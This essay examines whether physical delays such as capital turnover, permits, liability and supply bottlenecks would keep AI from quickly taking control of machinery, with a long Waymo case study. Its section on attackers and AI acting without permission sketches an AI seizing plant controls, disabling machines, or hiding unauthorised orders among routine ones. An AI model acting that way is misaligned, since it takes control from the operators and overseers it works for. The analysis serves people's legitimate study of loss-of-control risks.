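# Would physical delays keep AI from quickly taking control of the physical world?

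## What is the argument that physical delays protect human control?

The argument from physical delay is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, however capable they become, cannot quickly take control of machines, factories and infrastructure from humans, because changing the physical world takes time. Someone has to build the plant, get the permits, find the parts and repair what breaks. "Physical friction" is a name for all such obstacles outside the software.

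If the argument is right, people have years to notice and correct a bad course, even if AI software improves very fast. Otherwise, nearly all of the safety has to come from the AI systems themselves. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee splits the case for an AI catastrophe into three steps: people will build AI of superhuman intelligence, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. Lee takes the first step seriously and accepts much of the third, but he rejects the second. Much of the argument's appeal is that a person can believe it without believing that AI progress will stall or that AI systems will be trustworthy.

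AI progress shows little sign of stalling. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is Binder's term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.)

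The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy, though over decades and with people in charge throughout.

### Degrees of physical control

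Physical control is the degree to which people can, in practice, direct, stop or reverse what machines, factories and infrastructure do. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in general as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A grid operator whose instruments work but whose switches are dead can still sense and decide but can't intervene. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI can disrupt something they rely on.

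In the mildest case, AI only advises, as when a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis but still treats the patient. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking for such second opinions.

AI has more control when it directs people's work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee hopes nobody would put up with this, but thinks it would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a milder version, with AI coaching manual workers through their phones. They note that this requires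 advances only in thinking, not in robotics. This poses a problem for the argument from physical delay, because an AI that directs human workers can avoid most of the wait for hardware, though it would still have to wait for people and regulators to accept it.

AI may also run machines that people can still stop. In a driverless taxi, for example, software steers, but the rider picks the destination and the authorities can take away the operator's licence, as they did with the American company Cruise.

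At the worrying end of the scale, AI runs machines that people can no longer do without or can no longer stop. People can depend on machines and still control them, as farmers do with tractors. Cotra observes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines, but that the machines would produce nothing without people, and that the same is true in every other major sector. Still, the more people depend on machines, the more harm it does to stop them, and the ability to stop them offers little protection if that harm is too great to accept.

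AI's need for human labour also doesn't guarantee that people are in charge. In a post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems that, with their machines and power supply, could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. She adds that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Human rulers, after all, have always depended on the labour of people they controlled.

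### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a laboratory result and a changed economy. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises, and it may require new kinds of organisation, new norms and new laws. Narayanan's slide presentation of the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage: language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

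Different things slow each stage. Between method and product, the main one is the need for reliability. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. Reliability was also a problem in hospitals that used the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing.

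Once a product exists, habit and organisation limit how quickly it comes into widespread use. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old and a poor guide to present use. Still, a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, so access is a poor measure of how many have reorganised their work around it. That reorganisation took a long time with past technologies. Factory electrification, the standard example, took about four decades to show up in productivity.

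Binder reads the record differently. He says that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, and that the arrival of AGI would look more like an influx of skilled workers than like the spread of the car. The second point seems stronger to me, because much of the historical lag came from people redesigning their work around machines that could not adapt. A system that learns a job the way a new employee does would do some of that redesign itself. But we can't tell from the history of electric motors whether AI will learn that way.

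Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the chain that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot escape them by improving its own design. The "should be" matters because some of these limits, such as the rule that an engineer must sign off on a power station, are choices that people can reverse, unlike the time it takes to build the station. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, calling their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

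### The argument in premises

Assembled from the writings of Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI affects the physical world only through machines, or through people who act on its output.
2. Nearly all of the capital stock (the machines, vehicles, buildings and infrastructure now in use) needs people to run and maintain it. Handing it to AI means replacing it, refitting it or building anew.
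3. Physical friction slows all three, and better software does not remove the friction.
4. So AI will take over the running of the physical world slowly, over decades.
5. A change that large and that long leaves traces that people can see while it is going on.
6. People who see it will still have the means and the will to stop it or turn it back.
7. So physical delay protects human control.

Steps 1 to 4 concern speed, and a reader could accept all of them and still reject step 5 or 6. "Slow", "visible" and "correctable" are different conclusions, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

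Showing that the change will be slow requires rates, such as how long machinery stays in service, how quickly factories are built, and how many robots are made each year. Whether people can see the change depends on what gets recorded and who is looking. A new chip factory is hard to hide, but a software update that lets an AI schedule an existing factory can't be seen from outside. Even now, Narayanan and Kapoor remark, they and their opponents disagree about how fast AI is spreading, and each side grows more certain of its own reading as the data come in.

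Even a slow change may be hard for people to correct. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts scenarios of lost control by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, rather than by speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss, in which the AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It separately distinguishes sudden takeovers from damage that accumulates for years. The best-known slow scenario is the "gradual disempowerment" of Kulveit and colleagues, in which, as Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives pull the economy, culture and the state out of line with human preferences. Such a process could be slow throughout and still offer no obvious moment to object.

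Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, to show how long institutions take to adopt new tools. But this delay causes large, obvious problems that the institutions have not fixed, which suggests that a bureaucracy that is slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to remove it. Problems that develop quickly can also be correctable. The Flash Crash of 2010, a stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, was over within the day, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

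Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human control depends on safeguards as well as delay. They say that their economic case (better AI will not overcome the barriers to diffusion) and their safety case (people can control AI without first perfecting its values) overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. Their safety case relies on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted access, which people still have to put in place during the time that delay gives them.

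### Where the delay comes from, and the two main replies

Proponents of this argument point to five sources of delay. Capital turnover is slow because owners seldom scrap working machinery before it wears out or becomes obsolete. Regulators demand tests and approvals before a machine may do dangerous work unattended. Firms are cautious about handing such work to machines because they may be held liable for the result. Supply chains have bottlenecks, and Cotra and Lee discuss the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as the one for making AI chips. Hardware also breaks. Lee imagines a robot that goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

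One reply to premise 3, that better software leaves the friction unchanged, is that AI could speed up construction itself. Binder argues that physical production grows slowly today because nobody can manufacture workers. A new factory is useless without staff, so the American economy consumes about four fifths of what it makes and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could run robots well enough to replace human labour throughout physical production (full automation), factories could build robots that build more factories, and output would compound. Binder, Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion and estimate that the first doublings would take around a year each.

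The other reply is that competition pushes people to remove the delays. Many delays are steps that must wait for a person to approve, inspect or repair something, and anyone who drops such a step moves faster than rivals who keep it. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, credits a version of this argument to a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen. He answers that people can leave tactical decisions to AI and keep the strategic ones, as a taxi passenger does with a driver. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person must approve every action, the system will either lose out to a less safe rival or the person will end up approving actions without scrutiny. They still expect the market to favour human control on the whole, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Binder doubts that refusal can hold across borders,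 arguing that if one American state bans the robots, the build-out will move to a neighbouring state.

Each reply is weaker without the other. Robots that could build a power station in months would help little if the permit took six years, and scrapping the permit would not make concrete cure faster.

### Who disagrees with whom, and by how much

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee defend the argument, while Cotra, Binder, Davidson and Hadshar doubt that the delays would last long. But nearly all of them expect physical change to lag behind software. Davidson and Hadshar say that an industrial explosion would start later than an explosion in AI capabilities and run more slowly. They point out that a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, whereas millions of robots would take years to build even from a perfect design. Binder thinks that total output would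 take several years to double even if AGI arrived today.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Cotra about the length of the lag, but they are partly discussing different industries. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades and take many of their examples from medicine, transport and criminal justice. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the AI is capable enough, but she is speaking of the AI industry and its suppliers, which are lightly regulated and eager to automate. Both views could be right, since hospitals might take thirty years to make a change that chip factories make in three. The chip factories matter more to the question of who controls the machines that make more machines.

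They also place the delay at different points. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both groups agree that AI will spread gradually until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as they do it but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were in use within the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can produce such a system, because they think it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. They therefore expect much of the delay to come before the dangerous capability exists. If they are wrong, the only delays left are those that come afterwards, in construction, supply and law.

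Little research has gone into estimating those later delays. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how long particular physical technologies would take to develop with its help. It identifies only one public attempt at such an estimate, Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. He calculates that the system could double in size in weeks.

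## How long does it take to replace existing machinery, and must it be replaced?

If AI can run only new machines, its share of an industry can rise no faster than owners replace old machines with new ones, a process called capital turnover. A simple stock-and-flow model shows how much this limits the speed of the change.

Suppose that owners retire a fraction d of the original machines each year, that the total stock grows at a yearly rate g, and that AI runs every new machine. After t years a fraction (1 − d)^t of the original machines survives, while the whole stock is (1 + g)^t times its original size. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share that people still run, and AI runs the rest:

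AI-run share after t years = 1 − ((1 − d) / (1 + g))^t

If d = 7%, which roughly suits machines that last 14 years, and the stock grows by 2% a year, AI runs about 37% of the stock after five years. That share rises to 57% at 10% growth and 81% at 30%. If the stock doubles every year, about what Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect early in an industrial explosion, the share is about 98%.

Owners scrap old machines at the same rate in all four cases, and about 70% of the originals still work after five years. But if the total number of machines doubles every year, those originals are by then only one machine in 46. People could presumably still feed themselves with the old machines, but they would hold a very small part of the world's productive capacity. So the slow replacement of old machines protects human control only while the total number of machines grows slowly.

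### How long machines last

The average light vehicle on American roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). The average reached 13 years for the first time in 2026, according to the American edition of the Korean-language newspaper Herald Economy (2026). It has been rising for decades. SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing* (2026) cites government figures showing that the average age of passenger cars rose from 8.9 years in 2000 to 14.5 in 2025, and attributes much of the rise to the price of new cars.

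We can also use real figures for these vehicles in the formula. S&P Global Mobility counts 289 million of them and reports that owners scrap 4.5% a year, and S&P Global puts the fleet's growth at 3 million in a year, or about 1%. If every new vehicle from tomorrow were self-driving, self-driving vehicles would make up 24% of the fleet after five years and half of it after a little over 12 years. The real pace would be somewhat faster, because the formula treats every vehicle as equally likely to be scrapped, while owners tend to scrap the oldest first. If owners scrapped only vehicles that can't drive themselves, the self-driving share after ten years would be 52% instead of 43%.

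The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the service lives it assumes for industrial equipment when it values the country's capital. Many of them rest on Treasury studies from the 1970s to the 1990s, so they are only a rough guide. The right-hand column below is one divided by the service life, which approximates d for a stock of steady size.

| Type of capital | Service life (years) | Share retiring each year |
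| --- | --- | --- |
| Packaged software | 3 | 33% |
| Custom software | 5 | 20% |
| Metalworking machinery in vehicle factories | 14 | 7% |
| Communications equipment (most industries) | 15 | 7% |
| Light trucks | 17 | 6% |
| Metalworking machinery in steel and other primary metals | 27 | 4% |
| Steam engines and turbines | 32 | 3% |
| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 33 | 3% |

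American factories that make metals, machinery, vehicles, chips and other durable goods had only 4% more capacity in 2024 than in 2008, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Assessing U.S. Competitiveness in Durable Goods Manufacturing* (2025). That is growth of about a quarter of one percent a year. Their equipment averaged 9.2 years old in 2022 and 2023, the highest figure since 2011. With capacity growing that slowly and d at 7%, AI would run 31% of the machines after five years. However, these industries used less than 80% of their capacity throughout the period, so they could raise output a good deal without buying more equipment.

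The retirement rate can change quickly, as it has for coal power. American owners retired about 6.5% of their coal capacity in 2022 but only 1.5% in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025* (2026). At the start of 2025 they planned to close 8.5 gigawatts that year, but they closed only 2.6. The Department of Energy ordered several plants to stay available to support the grid, and other operators chose to postpone or cancel closures. Across power plants of all kinds, owners had planned to retire 12.3 gigawatts but retired 4.6, the least since 2008, according to the trade site Mining Connection (2026), which used the same agency's data.

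Owners keep old power plants running when electricity is short. A rapid build-out of AI and factories would need a lot of electricity, so it might well lower the retirement rate, d, while raising the growth rate, g. AI's share would then rise because people were adding new machines while the old ones kept running.

Machines that need no operator may also raise d. An owner deciding whether to scrap a working machine compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one, including the purchase price, because the money spent on the old machine is gone either way. This comparison usually favours keeping the old machine. But running costs include wages, so scrapping a ten-year-old machine may save money if the new one needs no operator.

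### The forty years of factory electrification

Before electricity, a factory's steam engine or waterwheel turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change from this system to motors on individual machines to between 1880 and 1930. Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1882, but David (1990) found that electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900. Their share reached half about two decades later.

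Part of the delay arose because power became much cheaper only after about 1914. But *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) attributes the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the unprofitability of replacing plants that still worked. Owners often added motors to their existing equipment. In group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that drove several machines, and the rest of the factory stayed much as it was.

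The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Managers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others. Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This is the history behind the forty-year lag that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

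Besides electricity, David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped to push industrial wages, relative to other prices, 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier. Investment in new plant was also high. The electric share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. In terms of the turnover formula, the non-electric share shrank by about 3% a year from 1900 to 1919 and by about 9% a year over the next decade. The pace nearly tripled once labour was expensive and firms were building new plants, and an AI boom could create at least the second condition.

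Factories came to depend on electricity before it made them much more productive, and the dependence matters more for physical control. By 1919, electric motors provided about half of the power driving American factory machinery, and central power stations had overtaken factories' own generators as the main source of electricity. A factory that attached a motor to its old shafting gained little from electricity, but it still stopped when the power went out. If AI follows the same course, firms could come to depend on it in old, badly arranged workplaces years before economists see much gain in productivity.

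### High-stakes uses and the comparison with the PC

Narayanan and Kapoor draw their more recent evidence of slow diffusion from software. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper they co-wrote, lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still rely on decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs. More complex methods are rare, and none of the uses involve transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to interpret, which makes it harder for testers to foresee how they will behave in new conditions.

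Their leading example is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the wards, it missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This is good evidence that a high test score can mislead. A failure like this may make the next buyer more careful, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt AI, since they were already using the tool when it performed so badly.

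Uptake looks much faster outside high-stakes work. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas the personal computer (PC) had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the number of users doesn't show how much they use it. Most used generative AI rarely, and the study behind the comparison estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. They add that a PC was expensive, while generative AI costs little to try. Depending on the measure, they say, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC.

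The point about intensity is fair, but the point about price helps their case less. Manufacturers had to build every PC and buyers had to pay for it, but generative AI ran on phones and computers that people already owned. The low price makes the comparison uneven, but it is also a reason for AI software to spread faster than earlier machines did, because the software doesn't have to wait for capital turnover.

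### Taking over machines that already exist

The same could be true of industrial machinery. A retrofit gives an existing machine new controls or software, so AI can run it without the owner replacing it. If owners retrofit a fraction r of the remaining human-run machines each year, the formula becomes:

AI-run share after t years = 1 − ((1 − d)(1 − r) / (1 + g))^t

With d at 7% and growth at 2%, retrofitting one machine in ten each year raises the five-year share from 37% to 63%, and retrofitting one in five raises it to 79%. Even an economy growing this slowly could therefore hand over most of its machinery to AI within a few years, if owners wanted to and the machines could be retrofitted.

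Some machines are hard to put under software control. Someone has to fit a lathe that has hand wheels with motors, sensors and a controller before software can operate it. Physical conversions can also take years. According to EIA, a coal unit at the Centralia plant in Washington state is scheduled to be converted to gas in 2028 instead of closing.

Changing a machine's controls is often a smaller job than replacing the machine. The United States Energy Association's *Modernizing the U.S. Coal Fleet* treats digitalisation, along with physical retrofits, as a way to keep old coal plants running longer. On BEA's figures, one steam turbine lasts as long as six generations of custom software. A 30-year-old power station may therefore have recent software in its control room, so its age is a poor guide to how soon AI could help run it.

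Google went from AI advice to AI control of its data-centre cooling in about two years, without waiting for the cooling equipment to wear out. In 2016 its AI subsidiary DeepMind described software that recommended settings, which human operators could then apply. By 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling directly, while operators supervised it and could take back control. However, Google owned the equipment, employed the engineers and had detailed sensor data, which few factory owners could match.

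Remote updates are faster still, because the manufacturer can change every connected machine at about the same time. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all that it had sold there, after the road safety regulator raised concerns that drivers could misuse its driver-assistance system. Tesla carried out the recall by sending the cars new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

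An accident in July 2024 showed how much damage the same kind of access can do. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it within an hour and a half. Microsoft estimated that the update had by then crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time, and some companies took days to recover.

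Stopping many machines at once takes far less skill than running them well, and it can still take physical control away from people. Tesla could change how its cars behaved because it had designed them and knew their hardware, but CrowdStrike grounded flights without needing to know anything about airlines.

New software also can't supply missing hardware, such as cameras for a forklift or a motor for a hand-turned valve. Two million cars are less than 1% of the American fleet, and the number of vehicles that can accept such an update grows mainly as people buy new ones. The spread of machines that software could run therefore still depends on how quickly old equipment is replaced, but that replacement began long before any AI was capable of running them. Firms have spent years buying networked equipment so that they can monitor it, maintain it and save energy. Much of the replacement may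 be done by the time a capable AI arrives. We can't tell how much from statistics on age and service life, because they don't record whether anyone can operate a machine over a network.

### Attackers and AI acting without permission

Owners or manufacturers still have to choose to make retrofits and updates of this kind, but an attacker doesn't need the owner's consent. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will change the labour market slowly but was far more worried about cyber and biological risks. They explain that their forecast for jobs relies on slow diffusion, but their view of misuse doesn't, because attackers can skip "the slow process of organizational adoption". Misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

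Their answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that these tools became mainly defensive because defenders had them too. But they do not expect a smooth transition this time. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and today schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also doubt that restricting access to the best models would delay misuse by more than a few months, because freely downloadable models are so close behind.

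Physical obstacles hinder some attackers. A biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to add safeguards at those steps. An attack on a computer network has few comparable steps, and the equipment the network controls is already in place.

Kapoor and Narayanan's concession covers only people who misuse AI, but part of the reasoning also applies to an AI system acting without anyone's permission. Organisations adopt AI slowly because managers have to choose a product, staff have to learn it and lawyers have to approve it. An AI system with unauthorised access to a plant's controls would not have to wait for any of them.

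An AI that seized existing machinery would, however, miss the long period of trial and error through which developers make a system reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original essay that much of what an organisation knows is tacit and not written down in a form a model could absorb. AI may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. A system that seized a steelworks would have to learn the plant's quirks while the people who already knew them were trying to shut it out. A more capable AI might learn faster, but it could get some of the information only from the plant and its workers.

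Slow diffusion is little protection against an AI, or a human attacker, that disables machines or threatens to do so. It protects better against an AI that intends to run the machines for months, because that takes reliability, local knowledge and, for now, staff on site who follow the system's directions. It also limits what an AI can reach, since breaking into a plant is harder than starting with an account and a job there. But companies give AI systems those accounts and jobs in the course of ordinary commercial adoption. An AI that already schedules a factory's production would not need to break in, and its first unauthorised order could be hard to tell apart from its routine ones.

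## Do regulation and liability slow the handover of machines to AI?

Companies that openly put AI in charge of machinery have to answer to regulators and courts. Regulators mostly act before a machine is used, by requiring it to have a permit, pass a test or meet a published standard. Under liability law, courts make manufacturers, operators and their insurers pay for harm after it happens. A company that expects to pay will limit what its machines do without being ordered to.

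Better AI shortens the delay from liability more than the delay from permits. A permit takes as long as the company needs to gather evidence and officials need to judge it, and improving a machine's software doesn't make officials review the evidence faster. Liability involves no fixed wait, because the company itself weighs the income from using a machine against the damages it expects to pay for accidents. It can go ahead once the machine is safe enough or the income is high enough.

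In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count regulation among the strongest forces slowing the spread of AI. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act. They predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars are probably the best test of that prediction, because they are dangerous machines that AI already operates on public roads, and regulators publish detailed records of them.

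### Two decades of self-driving cars

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2015 a legally blind man rode alone through Austin in its car, which had no steering wheel or pedals. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020.

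To show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a self-driving fleet has to drive about 250 million miles without killing anyone. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would need 50 years. The calculation starts from the death rate on American roads, which is about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n miles without a death show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. This limit equals the American rate when n is about 250 million.

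A fleet of 10,000 cars would need only six months, but that would mean putting 10,000 cars on the road before anyone knew they were safe. Developers avoid this by running simulations and counting more common events, such as injuries. Waymo's cars had driven 170 million autonomous miles by May 2026 and had 13 times fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers in the same areas, according to company figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

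Waymo's main rival, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, lost its permits at this stage. In August 2023 California let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

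Waymo went from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 50,000 a year later and 250,000 in April 2025. It reached 500,000 in May 2026 and was aiming for a million by the end of the year. By late October it operated in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. California publishes the most recent ride counts. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

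Freeways have been harder for Waymo, which stopped using them in May 2026 after its cars had trouble in construction zones. It began to return at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's DMV barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market.

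Waymo has also shown that people can quickly restrict a fleet that runs on software. On 20 April an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a fast road, slowed down but kept driving. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company changed the operating limits of all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day to keep them away from such roads. Finding out whether a fix has worked takes longer. In late 2025 Waymo issued an update to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations came after that update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and federal investigators opened a new inquiry only in November 2026.

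### What held the cars back

Software explains most of the wait for self-driving cars. In 2004 the car industry already made millions of vehicles a year that a person could drive safely, so the missing part was a replacement for the driver. Cotra and Lee largely agree about this in their conversation in Asterisk. Cotra thinks cognitive ability was the main bottleneck for self-driving cars and is now the main one for humanoid robots. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

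Regulation explains much less of the early delay. Arizona invited companies to test self-driving cars with few conditions in 2015, and Waymo needed five more years to open a driverless service there to the public. But the law can still keep out technology that works. Waymo has tested in Washington, DC, for two years with people behind the wheel because local law requires them. A bill there would let robotaxis start by 2028 and cap them at 800 across all companies, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

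Factory capacity doesn't appear to limit Tesla's robotaxi fleet, since the company builds more than 1.5 million cars a year. *Robotaxis sans volant* (2026), from the enthusiast site Tesla Mag, reports that the Texas register listed only 970 Tesla robotaxis on 25 October 2026, including 463 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Supply may restrict Waymo more, because it buys its vehicles from other manufacturers and fits them with sensors.

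Cost and demand now matter as well. Hong reports that Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. In California that quarter, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove had no passenger aboard. One explanation Hubbard offers is that the fleet has grown faster than demand. Staff also had to help the cars remotely about four times per hundred rides.

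The pause on freeways seems to have had a modest effect. Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged about 288,000 in July and August, 9% fewer than in June, then reached a record in September. In August the state approved a much larger service area covering 18 counties.

Waymo's growth figures can support either side of the argument about physical delay. The company had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and about 3,800 a year later. At that rate, the fleet doubles every nine months and would match the 289 million light vehicles on American roads after about 16 more doublings, or 12 years. If the fleet grew only as fast as rides did in California in the year to September, it would take 28 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because a taxi can do the work of several private cars and growth slows as markets fill up. But the gap between the two shows how little we can infer from a few years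 of data.

The sceptics, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lee, were right about how long it takes to make AI reliable enough for a dangerous job. But once Waymo's cars reached that point, regulators delayed them by months at a time, not decades, which supports the sceptics' critics. Lee still expects most taxis to have human drivers for years, because driverless fleets need factories and approvals. How quickly AI takes over other machines depends largely on whether each new kind needs its own two decades of software development, or whether a more general AI could learn to run many kinds at once.

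### The law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Products already in use stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them. The EU has not postponed the start date. The law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still gave that date on 4 December, although Ireland had not yet published a draft of its national law. In June, Hungary was the only member state to have adopted a national law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

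Software counts as a product under the directive, even when it is supplied as an online service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts may presume a defect if the company fails to hand over evidence. A company can't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited the flaw, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. Courts will also consider how a product keeps learning after its sale, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

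Under the directive, a manufacturer that can still send updates to a product remains in control of it, so it can be liable for a defect that an update introduces years after the sale. A company that retrofits old machines to run on its software therefore takes on some of that risk too.

But the directive does little for factory owners. Only natural persons can claim under it, and they cannot claim for damage to property they use exclusively for professional purposes. If an AI system wrecked a steelworks, injured workers could sue the system's developer under the directive, but the owner would have to rely on its contract or on national law. In 2025 the EU also withdrew a proposed companion law on AI liability. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a move away from liability and towards rules that companies must meet in advance.

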